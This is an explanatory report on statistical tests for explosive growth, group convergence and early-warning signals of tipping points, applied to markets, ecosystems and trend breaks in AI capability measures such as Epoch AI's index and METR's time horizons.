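The test result depends on the units. Savings earning 7 percent interest have a φ of 1.07 in dollars, so a powerful enough test would classify them as explosive. In the log ratio of two rivals, a constant growth advantage only adds drift, but a change in the drift partway through can still produce a false positive.

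*Explosive Behavior in the 1990s Nasdaq* (Phillips, Wu and Yu, 2011) introduced a test for explosive growth that lasts for only part of a record. The analyst runs the regression on an opening stretch of the data, then reruns it after adding each new reading until the record ends. The test statistic is the highest ratio found. For the 1990s Nasdaq share index, the method dated the start of explosive growth to mid-1995, more than a year before US Federal Reserve chair Alan Greenspan spoke of "irrational exuberance" in December 1996.

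In *Testing for Multiple Bubbles 1* (a 2013 working paper, published in a journal in 2015), Phillips, Shi and Yu vary the starting point as well as the end point, so their test searches every stretch of data above a minimum length. Because it searches more stretches, it needs a higher cut-off than the 2011 test. When the shortest stretch is a tenth of a long record, the 5 percent cut-off is 2.14, compared with 1.49 for the 2011 test.

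The recommended minimum length for a regression, as a share of the record, is 0.01 + 1.8/√T, where T is the number of readings. That is 19 readings out of 100, 12 out of 40 and 8 out of 20. With 20 quarterly readings, the first result would come after two years, from a regression on only eight readings.

To date a bubble, the analyst tests every permitted stretch of data ending at the current reading and keeps the highest ratio. The bubble starts at the first reading where that ratio exceeds its cut-off and ends when the ratio falls back below it, subject to a minimum duration. The method uses only data up to each reading, so an analyst could run it live.

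Phillips and colleagues applied both tests to the ratio of share prices to dividends in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, using 1,680 monthly readings from 1871 to 2010. Both tests detected explosive growth at the 1 percent significance level. The newer test identified episodes from November 1928 to September 1929, March 1986 to September 1987, and July 1995 to August 2001, among others. The 2011 test identified only two episodes and dated the start of the dot-com boom to July 1997, two years later than the newer test did.

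The newer method also reported an episode from October 2008 to April 2009, when prices were collapsing. A fall that speeds up can raise the ratio just as a rise can, so the analyst has to check the direction. Each month's cut-off allowed a 5 percent chance of a false signal, so about 80 of the 1,680 months would have crossed it even if the market had never been explosive.

### How long an explosive lead takes to detect

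The same paper reports high detection rates for short bubbles in simulated records of 100 readings, where φ rose from 1 to about 1.06 for part of the time. The newer test found explosive growth in 79 to 84 percent of records when the bubble lasted 10 readings and in 95 to 98 percent when it lasted 20. However, the series started at about 15 times the size of a typical shock, so growth of 6 percent in one period was nearly as large as the noise. Any alarm in the record also counted as a detection, and the test reported about 1.2 bubbles on average when there was one.

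A firm's lead may be much smaller relative to the shocks. Suppose the log lead is 0.20, φ is 1.05 a quarter, and the quarterly shocks have a standard deviation of 0.05. The lead grows by 0.01 in the first quarter, a fifth of a typical shock. Even an analyst who knew all these numbers beforehand would gain only 0.02 units of evidence that quarter by the CUSUM measure. With a threshold set for 100 quarters between false alarms, the CUSUM raises an alarm at 4.6 units. The evidence per quarter grows with the square of the lead, and if the shocks cancel out, the alarm comes after 33 quarters, a little over eight years. By then the log lead is 1.0, and the leader's sales have gone from 22 percent above the rival's to 2.7 times as much.

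With the two-path test, an analyst could tell a growing lead from a shrinking one much sooner because the noise was measurement error. Here every shock changes the lead itself, so the analyst can't average it out.

*Testing for explosive bubbles* (Skrobotov, 2022), a review of the field, describes a test for whether a bubble is running now. Changes get larger in an explosive series, so the test measures whether the changes in the last few readings trend upwards and compares the result with the same calculation on earlier stretches of the record. Astill and co-authors, who proposed the test in 2017, recommend using the last ten readings. It performed better than the 2013 method on short bubbles still running at the end of the record. But a 5 percent cut-off needs at least 20 earlier stretches for comparison, so the record must have about 40 readings even if the stretches overlap.

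### Bubbles that burst, and other false readings

A lead that grows explosively and then collapses within the record can look like one that always fades. Suppose a quantity starts at 1, grows 10 percent a period for nine periods to 2.36, and then falls back to 1. Over the first nine changes, the regression gives a φ of exactly 1.1. Adding the tenth change lowers the estimate to 0.45, because the highest reading comes just before a large fall.

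Phillips and colleagues let the test's starting point vary because a test with a fixed start can miss bubbles in a record with several collapses. They simulated 400 months of such prices. On the full record, the 2011 test gave a statistic of 0.71, below the 10 percent cut-off of 1.19. When they started it at the 201st month, the result passed the 5 percent level. The newer test gave strong evidence of bubbles on the full record. They also showed that, in long records, the 2011 method misses a second bubble if the first lasted longer. If the first was shorter, the method detects the second with a delay equal to the length of the first.

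Changes in volatility cause the opposite error, because when shocks become larger partway through a record, a run of big random moves can look like explosive growth. Skrobotov reports that the 2011 test then often finds bubbles that don't exist. The usual remedy is to calculate the cut-off from the data. The analyst multiplies each observed change by a fresh random number with an average of zero, adds up the results to make an artificial series, and calculates the test statistic for it. After many repetitions, the cut-off is the value that 5 percent of the artificial series exceed. Each artificial series has calm and volatile periods in the same places as the real one, but no bubble. Another version of the test uses only the direction of each change, up or down. Changes in volatility can't affect it, but it is less likely to detect growth that is strongly explosive.

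Analysts often add earlier changes to the regression to allow for errors that carry over from one reading to the next. When Phillips and colleagues chose the number of these terms by testing their significance, the newer test's false alarm rate at 100 readings rose from about 5 percent to 38 percent. At 400 readings it was 79 percent. They recommend fixing a small number of terms in advance.

Even a correct finding of explosive growth doesn't identify its cause. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout* (2026), which considers these tests for AI shares, points out that prices may be explosive because the underlying business is, especially in a young technology. Somebody studying compounding gains is looking for that case, and data on sales or profits would test for it more directly than share prices.

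### Pooling many short series

A single log ratio may contain too little information, but an analyst with data on many firms, cities or countries can test whether the whole group is drawing together. The most widely used method is the log t test of Phillips and Sul (2007), in *Transition Modeling and Econometric Convergence Tests*. Its default assumption is that the members are converging. It has four steps:

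1. In each period, divide every member's value by the group average. Call the result h, so that h is 1 for an average member.
2. Calculate H(t), the average of (h − 1)² across members, which measures how spread out the group is.
3. Drop the first 30 percent of periods and fit the regression log(H(1)/H(t)) − 2·log(log(t + 1)) = a + b·log t.
4. Reject convergence if b, divided by a standard error that allows for errors carrying over, is below −1.65.

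If the group is converging, H(t) falls towards zero and log(H(1)/H(t)) keeps rising. The double-logarithm term is a penalty for converging too slowly. With 20 periods, the typical distance from the average must shrink by about 36 percent between the sixth period and the twentieth to keep b at zero. The penalty matters when a group splits into two clubs that each converge internally. The spread across the whole group may fall for a while as the clubs tighten, but then it levels off and the penalty makes b negative.

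Random shocks to different members partly cancel in H(t), so the standard error of b shrinks with both the length of the record and the square root of the number of series. Phillips and Sul simulated groups of 50 to 200 series. The power columns below are for groups made up of two clubs whose levels differ by 10 percent. The other columns show how often the test wrongly rejected convergence in groups that were converging extremely slowly.

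| Periods | Power, 50 series | Power, 200 series | Wrong rejections, 50 series | Wrong rejections, 200 series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 57% | 92% | 30% | 56% |
| 20 | 61% | 97% | 15% | 23% |
| 40 | 78% | 100% | 9% | 11% |

With only ten periods, 200 series are enough to detect a fairly small permanent difference. But more series also make wrong rejections more common, because pooling reduces random error but does not reduce bias. When the true b was 0.1, the average estimate from ten periods was about −0.1 with both 50 and 200 series. Pooling estimates of φ does not reduce their bias either. An analyst who averaged the estimates for 1,000 firms, each with 20 readings and a φ of 0.9, would get a very precise but biased estimate of 0.72. Wrong rejections are rare when convergence is faster, falling to 4 percent or less in the simulations with a moderate speed of convergence, even with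 ten periods.

When the test rejects convergence for the whole group, Phillips and Sul look for clubs, which are smaller groups that do converge. They rank the members by their latest values, find a core group at the top that passes the test, and add other members one at a time if the enlarged group still passes. Then they repeat the process on the remaining members. They applied this method to consumer prices in 19 American metropolitan areas from 1918 to 2001. Because the price indices were all equal in the base year, the cities would have seemed to start together and then diverge, so Phillips and Sul discarded the first 42 years. The test firmly rejected convergence in the remaining data. San Francisco, Seattle and New York formed a club with high prices, six other cities formed a second club, and the other ten formed a third, for which the evidence of convergence was weak.

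An algorithm that sorts members into clubs will find differences between the clubs because it groups them to be different. An ordinary test of whether the clubs differ overstates the evidence because it treats them as fixed in advance. *Robust Inference Methods for Latent Group Panel Models under Possible Group Non-Separation* (2025) develops tests that account for the sorting and applies them to national incomes from 1951 to 2023.

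The test can also indicate convergence when a lead isn't shrinking, because it concerns ratios and analysts often apply it to logarithms. For the two firms with sales of 200 and 100 that both grow 10 percent a year, the logs of sales start at 5.30 and 4.61, a ratio of 1.15. After 50 years the logs are 10.06 and 9.37, and the ratio has fallen to 1.07. It will keep approaching 1, although the larger firm always sells twice as much as the smaller. If the logs grow steadily, the gap between them closes only when b is at least 2. A b between 0 and 2 means that growth rates are converging, but the leader may keep or extend its lead.

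## Rising variance and slow recovery as warning signs

Tests for explosive growth check whether φ has passed 1. A method from ecology and climate science tries to detect φ's rise towards 1 before it gets there. Some systems stay near a stable level for years and then jump to another when a slowly changing condition passes a threshold, called a tipping point. For example, a lake that receives a little more phosphorus every year may suddenly turn from clear to green. As the lake nears its tipping point, it should take longer to recover from small shocks, an effect ecologists call critical slowing down. If a market can tip from several rivals to one dominant firm in the same way, this method might give a warning before the leader's gains start to compound.

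### Why recovery slows

Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues (2016), in *Lack of Critical Slowing Down*, a study of stock market crashes, illustrate the theory with a simple equation for the level of a market, u:

du/dt = −h + 3u − u³

The slowly changing condition h pushes the market down. When h is 0, the market has two stable states, a high one at u = 1.73 and a low one at u = −1.73, with an unstable point between them at 0. As h rises, the high state and the unstable point move towards each other. At h = 2 they meet and disappear, and a market in the high state falls to the low one.

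Near the high state, a small deviation x shrinks at a rate α, which is the strength of the pull back. With random shocks dW of strength σ, the deviation follows

dx = −αx·dt + σ·dW

Readings taken at intervals of Δ then follow the first-order autoregression with φ = e^(−αΔ). As h approaches 2, the pull α falls to zero and φ rises to 1.

The variance rises too, because old shocks linger while new ones arrive. If each period's shock has variance σ², the variance V of the deviations must satisfy V = φ²V + σ², so

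V = σ²/(1 − φ²)

That is 1.33σ² when φ is 0.5 and 5.3σ² when φ is 0.9. The table follows Guttal and colleagues' equation towards the tipping point, with readings 0.1 time units apart:

| h, as a share of its tipping value | Pull α | φ | Variance, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.0 | 0.55 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 4.0 | 0.67 | 1.5 |
| 95% | 1.2 | 0.89 | 5.2 |
| 99.5% | 0.35 | 0.97 | 17 |

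Halfway to the tipping point, φ has risen by only 0.12. Close to the tipping point, α is proportional to the square root of the remaining distance, so most of the change comes at the end.

### From a series to a warning

Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues (2012), in *Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Subtract a smoothed version of the series from the readings, because a slow trend would itself raise φ.
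2. Take a window half as long as the record and slide it forward one reading at a time.
3. Calculate φ and the variance, or its square root, in each window.
4. Use Kendall's τ to test whether they rise from window to window.

Kendall's τ is the number of pairs of windows in which the later value is higher, minus the number in which it is lower, divided by the total number of pairs. If five successive windows give φ values of 0.42, 0.48, 0.45, 0.57 and 0.61, nine of the ten pairs rise and one falls, so τ is 0.8.

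A high τ can easily arise by chance. With 40 readings and a window of 20, each window shares 19 of its readings with the next, so the estimates change smoothly and may drift upwards for a long time. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, give an example of a stable simulated system with a τ of 0.7 for autocorrelation. They warn that the textbook significance test for τ will find a trend in any large enough dataset because it assumes independent values. An analyst can instead simulate many stable series with the same φ and see how often their τ is at least as high as that of the real series.

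Short windows also give poor estimates of φ. The standard error is roughly √((1 − φ²)/n), which is 0.19 for 20 readings when φ is 0.5. A rise to 0.7 is a change of only about one standard error, and the small-sample bias pulls both estimates down. If an analyst compares separate windows of 20 readings from before and after the rise, with a 5 percent false alarm rate, the power to detect the rise is about 20 percent. Reaching 90 percent power takes about 270 readings in each window. The variance is no easier to use. Although it grows by 47 percent when φ goes from 0.5 to 0.7, its standard error in a 20-reading window is about 41 percent.

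Longer windows bring a different problem. Lehnertz (2024), in *Time-series-analysis-based detection of critical transitions*, explains that the calculation treats the system as roughly unchanging within each window, which is less true of longer windows. *A theory of spatial early warning signals for tipping points* (2026) adds that rolling windows smooth out the trend the analyst is looking for.

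Filling gaps by interpolation creates false autocorrelation, because each filled-in value lies between its neighbours. A daily AI capability series that repeats each model's score until the next release would also show false autocorrelation.

### How often the indicators are wrong

Boettiger and Hastings estimated error rates for three records: 40 readings from a simulated population heading for collapse, 16 from a laboratory tank of water fleas that experimenters were pushing towards a crash, and 121 from an Antarctic ice core. For each record, they fitted one model of a stable system and one of a system that loses stability at a steady rate, then simulated 500 series from each model. They tested how well the trend in variance could tell the two groups of series apart, and compared its performance with that of a direct test of which model made the data more probable.

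| Record | False alarms when detecting 90% of collapses: variance | The same: likelihood | Collapses detected at 5% false alarms: variance | The same: likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population, 40 readings | 49% | 55% | 25% | 61% |
| Water fleas, 16 readings | 81% | 35% | 5.0% | 34% |
| Ice core, 121 readings | 93% | 0% | 5.4% | 100% |

In the ice-core and water-flea data, the variance trend did about as well as guessing. The ice-core readings contained enough information to separate the two models perfectly, but the sliding window discarded it. With 16 readings, even the likelihood test raised a false alarm in about a third of stable series.

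The likelihood test had an advantage because the series came from the two models it compared. But the models also met the assumptions behind the variance trend, so Boettiger and Hastings call their results a best case for both methods.

### Collapses that happen by chance

Researchers have often tested these indicators on famous past collapses. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, show why such tests overstate how well the indicators work. The prosecutor's fallacy is to confuse the chance that an innocent person would match the evidence with the chance that a person who matches is innocent. In 1968 the California Supreme Court reversed a conviction that rested on odds of less than 1 in 12 million that a random person would match the culprit's description. In a large population, several innocent people may match.

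Past collapses raise the same problem, because a long enough history is likely to include a rare accident. Boettiger and Hastings simulated a population that dies out if it falls below a threshold, and kept its environment constant so that it never came closer to a tipping point. The population still collapsed by chance in 266 runs. Before these collapses, variance and autocorrelation tended to rise more than in the full set of runs. To cross the threshold despite the pull back to normal, a population has to take many downward steps in quick succession. Successive readings are then more alike and spread further from the average, as they would near a tipping point. The model-based test found no loss of stability in any of the 266 runs.

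The ecologist J. M. Drake suggested that this bias could help forecast collapses that happen by chance. Boettiger and Hastings (2013), in *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions*, replied that the same pattern appears before any large deviation. They showed this in a model with only one stable state, where the system always returns, so there is no collapse to forecast. Such deviations are also fast, so any warning would leave little time to respond.

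An analyst who studied only markets that ended up with one dominant firm would run into the same bias. Some of those firms would have won through a run of luck, and the data from just before they took over would still appear to contain a warning.

### Lakes, stock markets and beehives

The indicators have done poorly in most tests that include systems that didn't tip. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, tested them on plankton from nine lakes. They used 44 series from plankton groups that had passed a tipping point and 242 from groups that hadn't. The series were 9 to 30 years long, with a median of 17. The team prepared the data in whichever way gave the best results for the lakes that tipped.

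On yearly data, the standard rolling window classified only 29 percent of series correctly, with a 95 percent range of 14 to 51 percent. The best approach pooled several plankton series and extended the window with each new reading instead of sliding it. It was right 71 percent of the time, but its range of 47 to 87 percent still included the 50 percent expected from chance. In one version of the monthly test, a machine-learning model detected 92 percent of the tipping cases, but it also flagged about 80 percent of the cases that did not tip.

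One problem is that sudden changes in nature are often not tipping points. Of the 18 plankton groups in the nine lakes, only four changed as the theory describes. Other groups changed abruptly, but O'Brien and colleagues could not identify a threshold.

Guttal and colleagues looked for slowing down before stock market crashes in three American and two European indices. Autocorrelation rose little or not at all before any of the crashes, but variance rose strongly. Larger shocks could explain this, since the variance V = σ²/(1 − φ²) increases with shock size σ even if autocorrelation φ stays the same. They concluded that the crashes probably came from growing shocks, which can knock a market out of a stable state well before the tipping point.

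Another possible explanation is that prices had already left any stable level before the crashes of 1929, 1987 and 2000. Tests by Phillips and colleagues found explosive growth before all three, and if those tests were right, the theory gives no reason to expect slowing down.

Rising variance was also an imperfect warning sign. In 115 years of Dow Jones index data, Guttal and colleagues found sixteen episodes in which variance rose very steadily. Nine preceded a financial crisis, and seven were false alarms. Every major crash had a warning, but the lead time ranged from a few months to about five years, so an investor would have had little idea when to sell.

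Brock and Carpenter (2012), in *Early Warnings of Regime Shift When the Ecosystem Structure Is Unknown*, estimate the predictable and random movements of a series separately to distinguish larger shocks from a weaker pull. They found that the uncertainty of their indicators becomes large near the transition, when the analyst most needs them.

The indicators can fail even when the theory applies. In *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026) used models of a bee colony to confirm that recovery should slow before a collapse. But in simulations, the rise in the indicators took about 1,600 days to become statistically significant, and one year of data wasn't enough even with ten readings a day.

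They then analysed temperatures from ten real hives in northern Italy, five of which were infested with parasitic mites and collapsed. Each indicator can be judged by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen collapsing hive above a randomly chosen surviving one, which is 0.5 for a guess. With daily data, this probability was 0.32 for variance and 0.48 for autocorrelation. With readings every 20 minutes, it was 0.53 and 0.38. A simple fall in average temperature did better, with 0.57 for daily data and 0.66 for 20-minute readings. But with five hives in each group, the standard error of each probability is about 0.2, so none of these results is clearly different from guessing.

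In the colony models, the number of bees declines gradually to zero as deaths increase, so the level itself is a warning sign. Likewise, if a rival is slowly losing customers, its falling market share may be easier to notice than a change in φ.

*Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) found no consistent slowing down before roads iced over. The study also applied its method to artificial series whose recovery did slow, to test whether the method could detect the pattern at all. Other studies could copy this check, because without it a negative result may only mean that the record was too short.

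### Tipping points without a signal

An analyst may also measure the wrong thing. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2026) considers a system with many variables, only one of which is losing stability. The analyst observes a mixture of that variable and others whose fluctuations stay the same.

As a variable loses stability, its variance is inversely proportional to the square root of the remaining distance to the tipping point. Suppose the analyst raises an alarm when the variance of a series is 50 percent above its starting value. If the series consists only of that variable, the alarm comes 56 percent of the way to the tipping point. If the variable supplies only a tenth of the initial variance, its own variance must grow sixfold to raise the total by 50 percent, and the alarm comes 97 percent of the way there.

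A company's total sales could hide that one of its twenty markets was about to tip. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen conclude that the absence of a signal isn't evidence of safety. An analyst who ignores the mixture of markets will also think the tipping point is further away than it is.

Other systems tip without slowing down. In their review *Early warning signals*, Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013) describe models in which variance falls before a collapse, and changes caused by a single large outside shock. They also cite a study that found no slowing before 25 abrupt climate changes in the last ice age, though later work reached a different conclusion. Recovery can also slow and then speed up again as a system changes smoothly from one condition to another, without any threshold. The early part of that record may look the same as the approach to a tipping point.

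### Where the indicators have worked

The best results come from experiments in which researchers already understood the mechanism. Boettiger and colleagues describe studies of yeast and cyanobacteria in which populations recovered more slowly as they approached a known tipping point. In Wisconsin, ecologists added a predator to a lake to change its food web and used a neighbouring lake for comparison. Variance and autocorrelation rose in the treated lake before it tipped. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, a review, considers shallow lakes the ecosystems where theory most strongly predicts slower recovery. It also describes a lake whose sediments show that it flickered between clear and murky water for years before turning murky permanently.

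*Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals* (Pavithran and Sujith, 2021) tested the indicators on a metre-long air duct with an electrically heated wire mesh inside. When the heating passes a certain power, the air starts to vibrate violently. Autocorrelation rose well before the vibration began, but variance rose only at about the time it began. The sensor took 10,000 readings a second, far more than any economic series provides.

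They also varied how quickly the voltage increased, and found that faster increases gave shorter warnings. At very fast rates, there might be no time to act. A process that is speeding up would therefore give less warning as it accelerates.

Some apparent false alarms may be real warnings of a different change. *Early Warning Signals Appear Long Before Dropping Out* (2026) looked at students' scores in maths practice and found that about 78 percent of those with early signals later had a major change in their results. That supports the method, but how strongly depends on how many students without signals also changed. The signals also don't predict the direction of the change, so a student about to improve may produce the same pattern as one about to drop out.

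A weak warning sign can still be useful if a false alarm does little harm. Proverbio and colleagues suggest that beekeepers might benefit from an imperfect warning a month ahead if it led them to take preventive action.

### When a market could meet the conditions

To apply the theory to a market, there must be a balance that can break. Suppose two messaging services split a market equally, and each quarter a fifth of customers reconsider which one to use. They prefer the more popular service, and the probability that they choose service A is 1/(1 + e^(−b(2s − 1))), where s is A's market share and b measures how much popularity matters to them. For small deviations from an even split, this gives

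φ = 0.8 + 0.1·b

The 0.8 comes from customers who stay where they are, and the rest from those who follow the crowd. If popularity doesn't matter, φ is 0.8 and a lead halves in about 3 quarters. When b is 1, φ is 0.9 and a lead takes 6.6 quarters to halve. When b reaches 2, φ is 1 and the even split is no longer stable. When b is 2.5, φ is 1.05, and a small lead grows until one service has about 86 percent of the market.

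Critical slowing down could be a warning sign of this change if b rose slowly, perhaps because group chats became more important. It couldn't show which service would win, since either could pull ahead.

Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen explain that the warning also requires shocks to come and go much faster than the market recovers, and the market to recover much faster than b changes. If the market's recovery has a half-life of three to seven quarters, b would have to change over decades. If b passed 2 within a year or two, the market would tip before its fluctuations showed the loss of stability.

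Even if the change were slow, five years of quarterly accounts would show little. At a φ of 0.8, the standard error from 20 readings is 0.13, so a rise to 0.9 is less than one standard error. Daily data over the same five years would barely help, because they would still cover only about six half-lives. A market that recovers faster is more promising. If riders and drivers switched between two taxi apps so readily that half of any lead disappeared in a day, 270 daily readings would take only nine months to collect.

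Once φ is above 1, there is no stable state to return to, so there is no recovery to measure. The indicators therefore can't show whether a compounding process is accelerating. AI time horizons, for example, have risen since 2019 without settling at any level. An analyst could subtract the trend and study the deviations from it, but a rising φ would then show only that the deviations last longer, not that the trend is getting steeper. The gap between two AI developers would suit these indicators better if it had stayed near some usual size through many releases and returned there after each surprise.

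After a large shock, the analyst can time the recovery directly. *Slow Recovery from Local Disturbances* considers this approach for ecosystems. A shock k times the usual size gives about as much information about φ as k² ordinary readings, provided the analyst knows the normal level. If an outage cut a messaging service's market share by ten times its usual quarterly change, watching customers return over the next year or so would be about as informative as 100 ordinary quarters. But recovery from a shock that large may not follow the same φ as recovery from small ones, and if the market is near its tipping point, the outage could push it past that point.

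## Trend-break tests on AI capability measures

AI capability has no stable level to return to, so researchers look for a change in its growth rate. In its April 2026 study, Epoch AI combined several of the methods described above by comparing candidate curves, searching for a changepoint and testing forecasts as the record grew.

### Four measures and eight curves

Epoch AI ran the tests on four measures of AI capability:

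- The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI added a result for GPT-3.5 to take the record back to March 2022.
- The natural logarithm of METR's time horizon.
- A maths index, which Epoch AI built from models' answers to individual questions in several benchmarks and competitions.
- An index of WeirdML V2, in which models write code to solve unusual machine-learning problems.

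Epoch AI built the last two indices with item response theory, a method from educational testing. It assumes that a model with ability θ answers a question correctly with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where b is the question's difficulty and a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. With a at 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty is right half the time, and a model one unit stronger is right 73 percent of the time. The analyst looks for the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce the results. Because the models share many questions, the method can compare two of them even if they took partly different tests.

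The eight candidate curves, for a score y at time t, were:

| Curve | Formula | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | 2 |
| Reasoning split | one line for reasoning models, another for the rest | 4 |
| Piecewise line | one line, or two that join at a breakpoint | 2 or 4 |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c·ln t) | 3 |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | 3 |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p | 4 |
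| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) | 3 |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | 3 |

The time horizon is already in logs, so fitting an exponential to it means the growth rate itself grows exponentially. Epoch AI constrained the last five curves so that a rising score could only bend upwards. Only the reasoning split and the piecewise line could have shown a slowdown.

### Forecasting six months ahead

Epoch AI prepared each dataset in four ways: only the record-setting models, only the main numbered releases, and two daily series built from the record scores. One daily series repeated the best score until a better model came out. The other drew a straight line from each record to the next, which keeps a burst of releases from looking like faster progress.

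The expanding-window test began with four or five readings, enough to fit each curve. Epoch AI measured forecast errors for the next reading and for readings up to 3, 6, 9 and 12 months ahead. It chose six months as the main measure in advance so that it could not pick whichever distance favoured a particular curve. The first forecasts started from January 2024 for the time horizon, June 2024 for ECI, September 2024 for maths and January 2025 for WeirdML.

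These forecasts overlap heavily. The span from June 2024 to April 2026 contains fewer than four separate six-month periods, and WeirdML has only two and a half. The earliest ECI forecasts also predate OpenAI's release of its first reasoning model in September 2024, so no curve could have predicted the change. The test partly measures how quickly each curve adjusted afterward.

Epoch AI then checked whether the winning curve depended on a few readings. It removed each model in turn, or a tenth of the days for the daily series, and ranked the curves again. A curve joined the best-performing group if it beat the overall winner in at least 5 percent of these trials. With 20 models or fewer, one trial is at least 5 percent of the total, so a curve could qualify by winning when a single model was removed.

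### Three speed-ups and one straight line

A single trend line was not the best fit for ECI, the time horizon or maths. Separate trends for reasoning models and other models fit best across the three measures. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump in score and then improved about two to three times as fast as other models. These conclusions held for all four ways of preparing the data.

On each measure, several upward-bending curves fit about as well as the reasoning split, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. The difference matters for deciding whether AI progress compounds. The split implies that a new technique raised the growth rate once and progress has been steady since, while a quadratic or hyperbolic curve implies that the growth rate keeps rising. The study supports a speed-up but does not show which of these is happening.

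Epoch AI's split also had an advantage over an ordinary changepoint search because it sorted the models using outside knowledge of how they work. By April 2026, though, researchers already knew that progress had sped up around the time reasoning models arrived. The reasoning-model label also covers several changes that came within a few months of each other. Companies used more computing power on each answer, trained models to produce long chains of reasoning, and relied more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. The trend can't show how much each change contributed.

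The single line did best on WeirdML, where models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests companies have not aimed their recent reinforcement learning at such conditions. The three measures on which progress sped up consist mostly of programming and maths, where a computer can check the answer. Progress may not have sped up in work that is harder to check.

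The industry-wide trend can also hide different trends at different companies. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), an ongoing forum thread, argues that the 2024 break in ECI came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed no speed-up then, but their rate of improvement roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company sped up once and then led the field. On this account, Anthropic's break may reflect the same change in training, made later. An analyst who fitted only the best model at each date might mistake these two separate speed-ups for continuing acceleration.

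### From seven months to less than four

METR's 2025 paper estimated that its time horizon measure doubles every seven months, but noted that the trend might have quickened in 2024, to one doubling every three to five months. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the next revision of the measure, points out that this suggestion rested on only six models.

METR's revision of January 2026 added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. The table shows its estimates between the original one and the 3.6 months reported in November 2026:

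| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months | 3.3 times |
| 2023 onwards | 4.3 months | 6.9 times |
| 2024 and 2025 | about 4 months | 8 times |
| 2025 only | about 3 months | 16 times |
| Recent models, November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10 times |

A doubling time estimated from one year of models is rough. Suppose ten readings are spread evenly over a year and each has a 95 percent range of a factor of two either way. If the errors are independent, a measured doubling time of three months has a 95 percent range of about 2.4 to 4.0 months. That range excludes a doubling time of seven months, but it does not show that growth was faster in 2025 than in 2024.

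Part of the speed-up might also depend on the success rate that METR chose. METR publishes a second horizon, for tasks that a model completes 80 percent of the time. A commenter on the forum post saw rapid improvement there up to OpenAI's o3 and a return to the earlier, slower slope afterwards. METR has described the two trends as very similar. The formula that it fits to each model's results is

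ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β·log₂(t)

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, α is the model's strength, and β is how fast success falls as tasks get longer. The 50 percent horizon is then 2^(1.39/β) times the 80 percent horizon, so the two can drift apart only if β differs between models. Since METR's predictions improved when all models shared one β, the drift is weak evidence of a slowdown.

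The forum post predicted that growth would return to the seven-month pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of companies' computing budgets and could no longer expand so fast. Even then, two years of doubling every 3.5 months would leave horizons about ten times as long as the old trend would have, and that ratio would persist after growth returned to the old pace.

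### When the tasks ran out

By May 2026, METR had too few hard tasks to measure the best models. Suppose its longest tasks take people eight hours, and the slope β is 0.6. A model that passes 80 percent of those tasks gets a horizon of 40 hours, because the fitted curve falls to 50 percent only at that length, well beyond the longest task. The horizon would be 21 hours if the model passed 70 percent and 101 hours if it passed 90 percent. With only ten such tasks, one more success or failure can change the horizon by a factor of about two.

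METR's page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 without time horizons, so the record had a gap at the top of the range from May to November.

Kinniment and colleagues filled the gap in November with a new set of tasks and added a combined score, the METR Capability Index (MCI). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some of the new tasks are more open-ended, and METR estimates that some would take people far longer than the old ones. Models did worse on tasks that require judgment. They designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

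Changing the tasks partway through a series can create a jump in level. ErnestScribbler tested an error of a factor of 2.3 in human task times and found that it barely changed doubling times, because it affected every model alike. The same error would change them if it affected only the new tasks. From GPT-5's horizon in August 2025 to about 40 hours in November 2026, the doubling time is 3.8 months, but it would be 5.3 months if the human times for the new tasks were 2.3 times too long. Most of the human times for the old tasks were measured, but 29 percent were experts' estimates, according to Nguyen and Fithian. Running a few old models on both sets of tasks would help show whether the two scales agree.

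METR has also proposed a measure that doesn't depend on passing or failing, called the expenditure horizon. It is the budget at which an agent and a person with the same money make equal progress on a problem. Above that budget, the person does better. In METR's test on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, the agents' horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000. METR considers capability trends a lagging measure, because an improvement appears in them only once a finished model has it.

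### Shared benchmarks and shared errors

ECI, the time horizon and the maths index all show progress speeding up, but they aren't independent measures. ECI and much of the maths index draw on Epoch AI's own benchmark archive. Benchmark writers also choose questions that separate the models available at the time, and companies train their models on similar problems. A change in either practice could make several measures speed up at the same time, even if overall ability had grown steadily.

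The formula for ability is a further source of risk because it determines how much ability each gain in score represents. With a at 1, a rise from 50 to 73 percent counts as one unit, and so does a rise from 73 to 88 percent. If a tenth of the questions on a test are faulty, no model can score above 90 percent. A model three units above the test's difficulty should score 95 percent but scores 86, which the formula converts to only 1.8 units above. When a sound new test replaces the old one, progress appears to speed up. Epoch AI corrected for such ceilings, and for lucky guesses, in the WeirdML index but not in the maths index.

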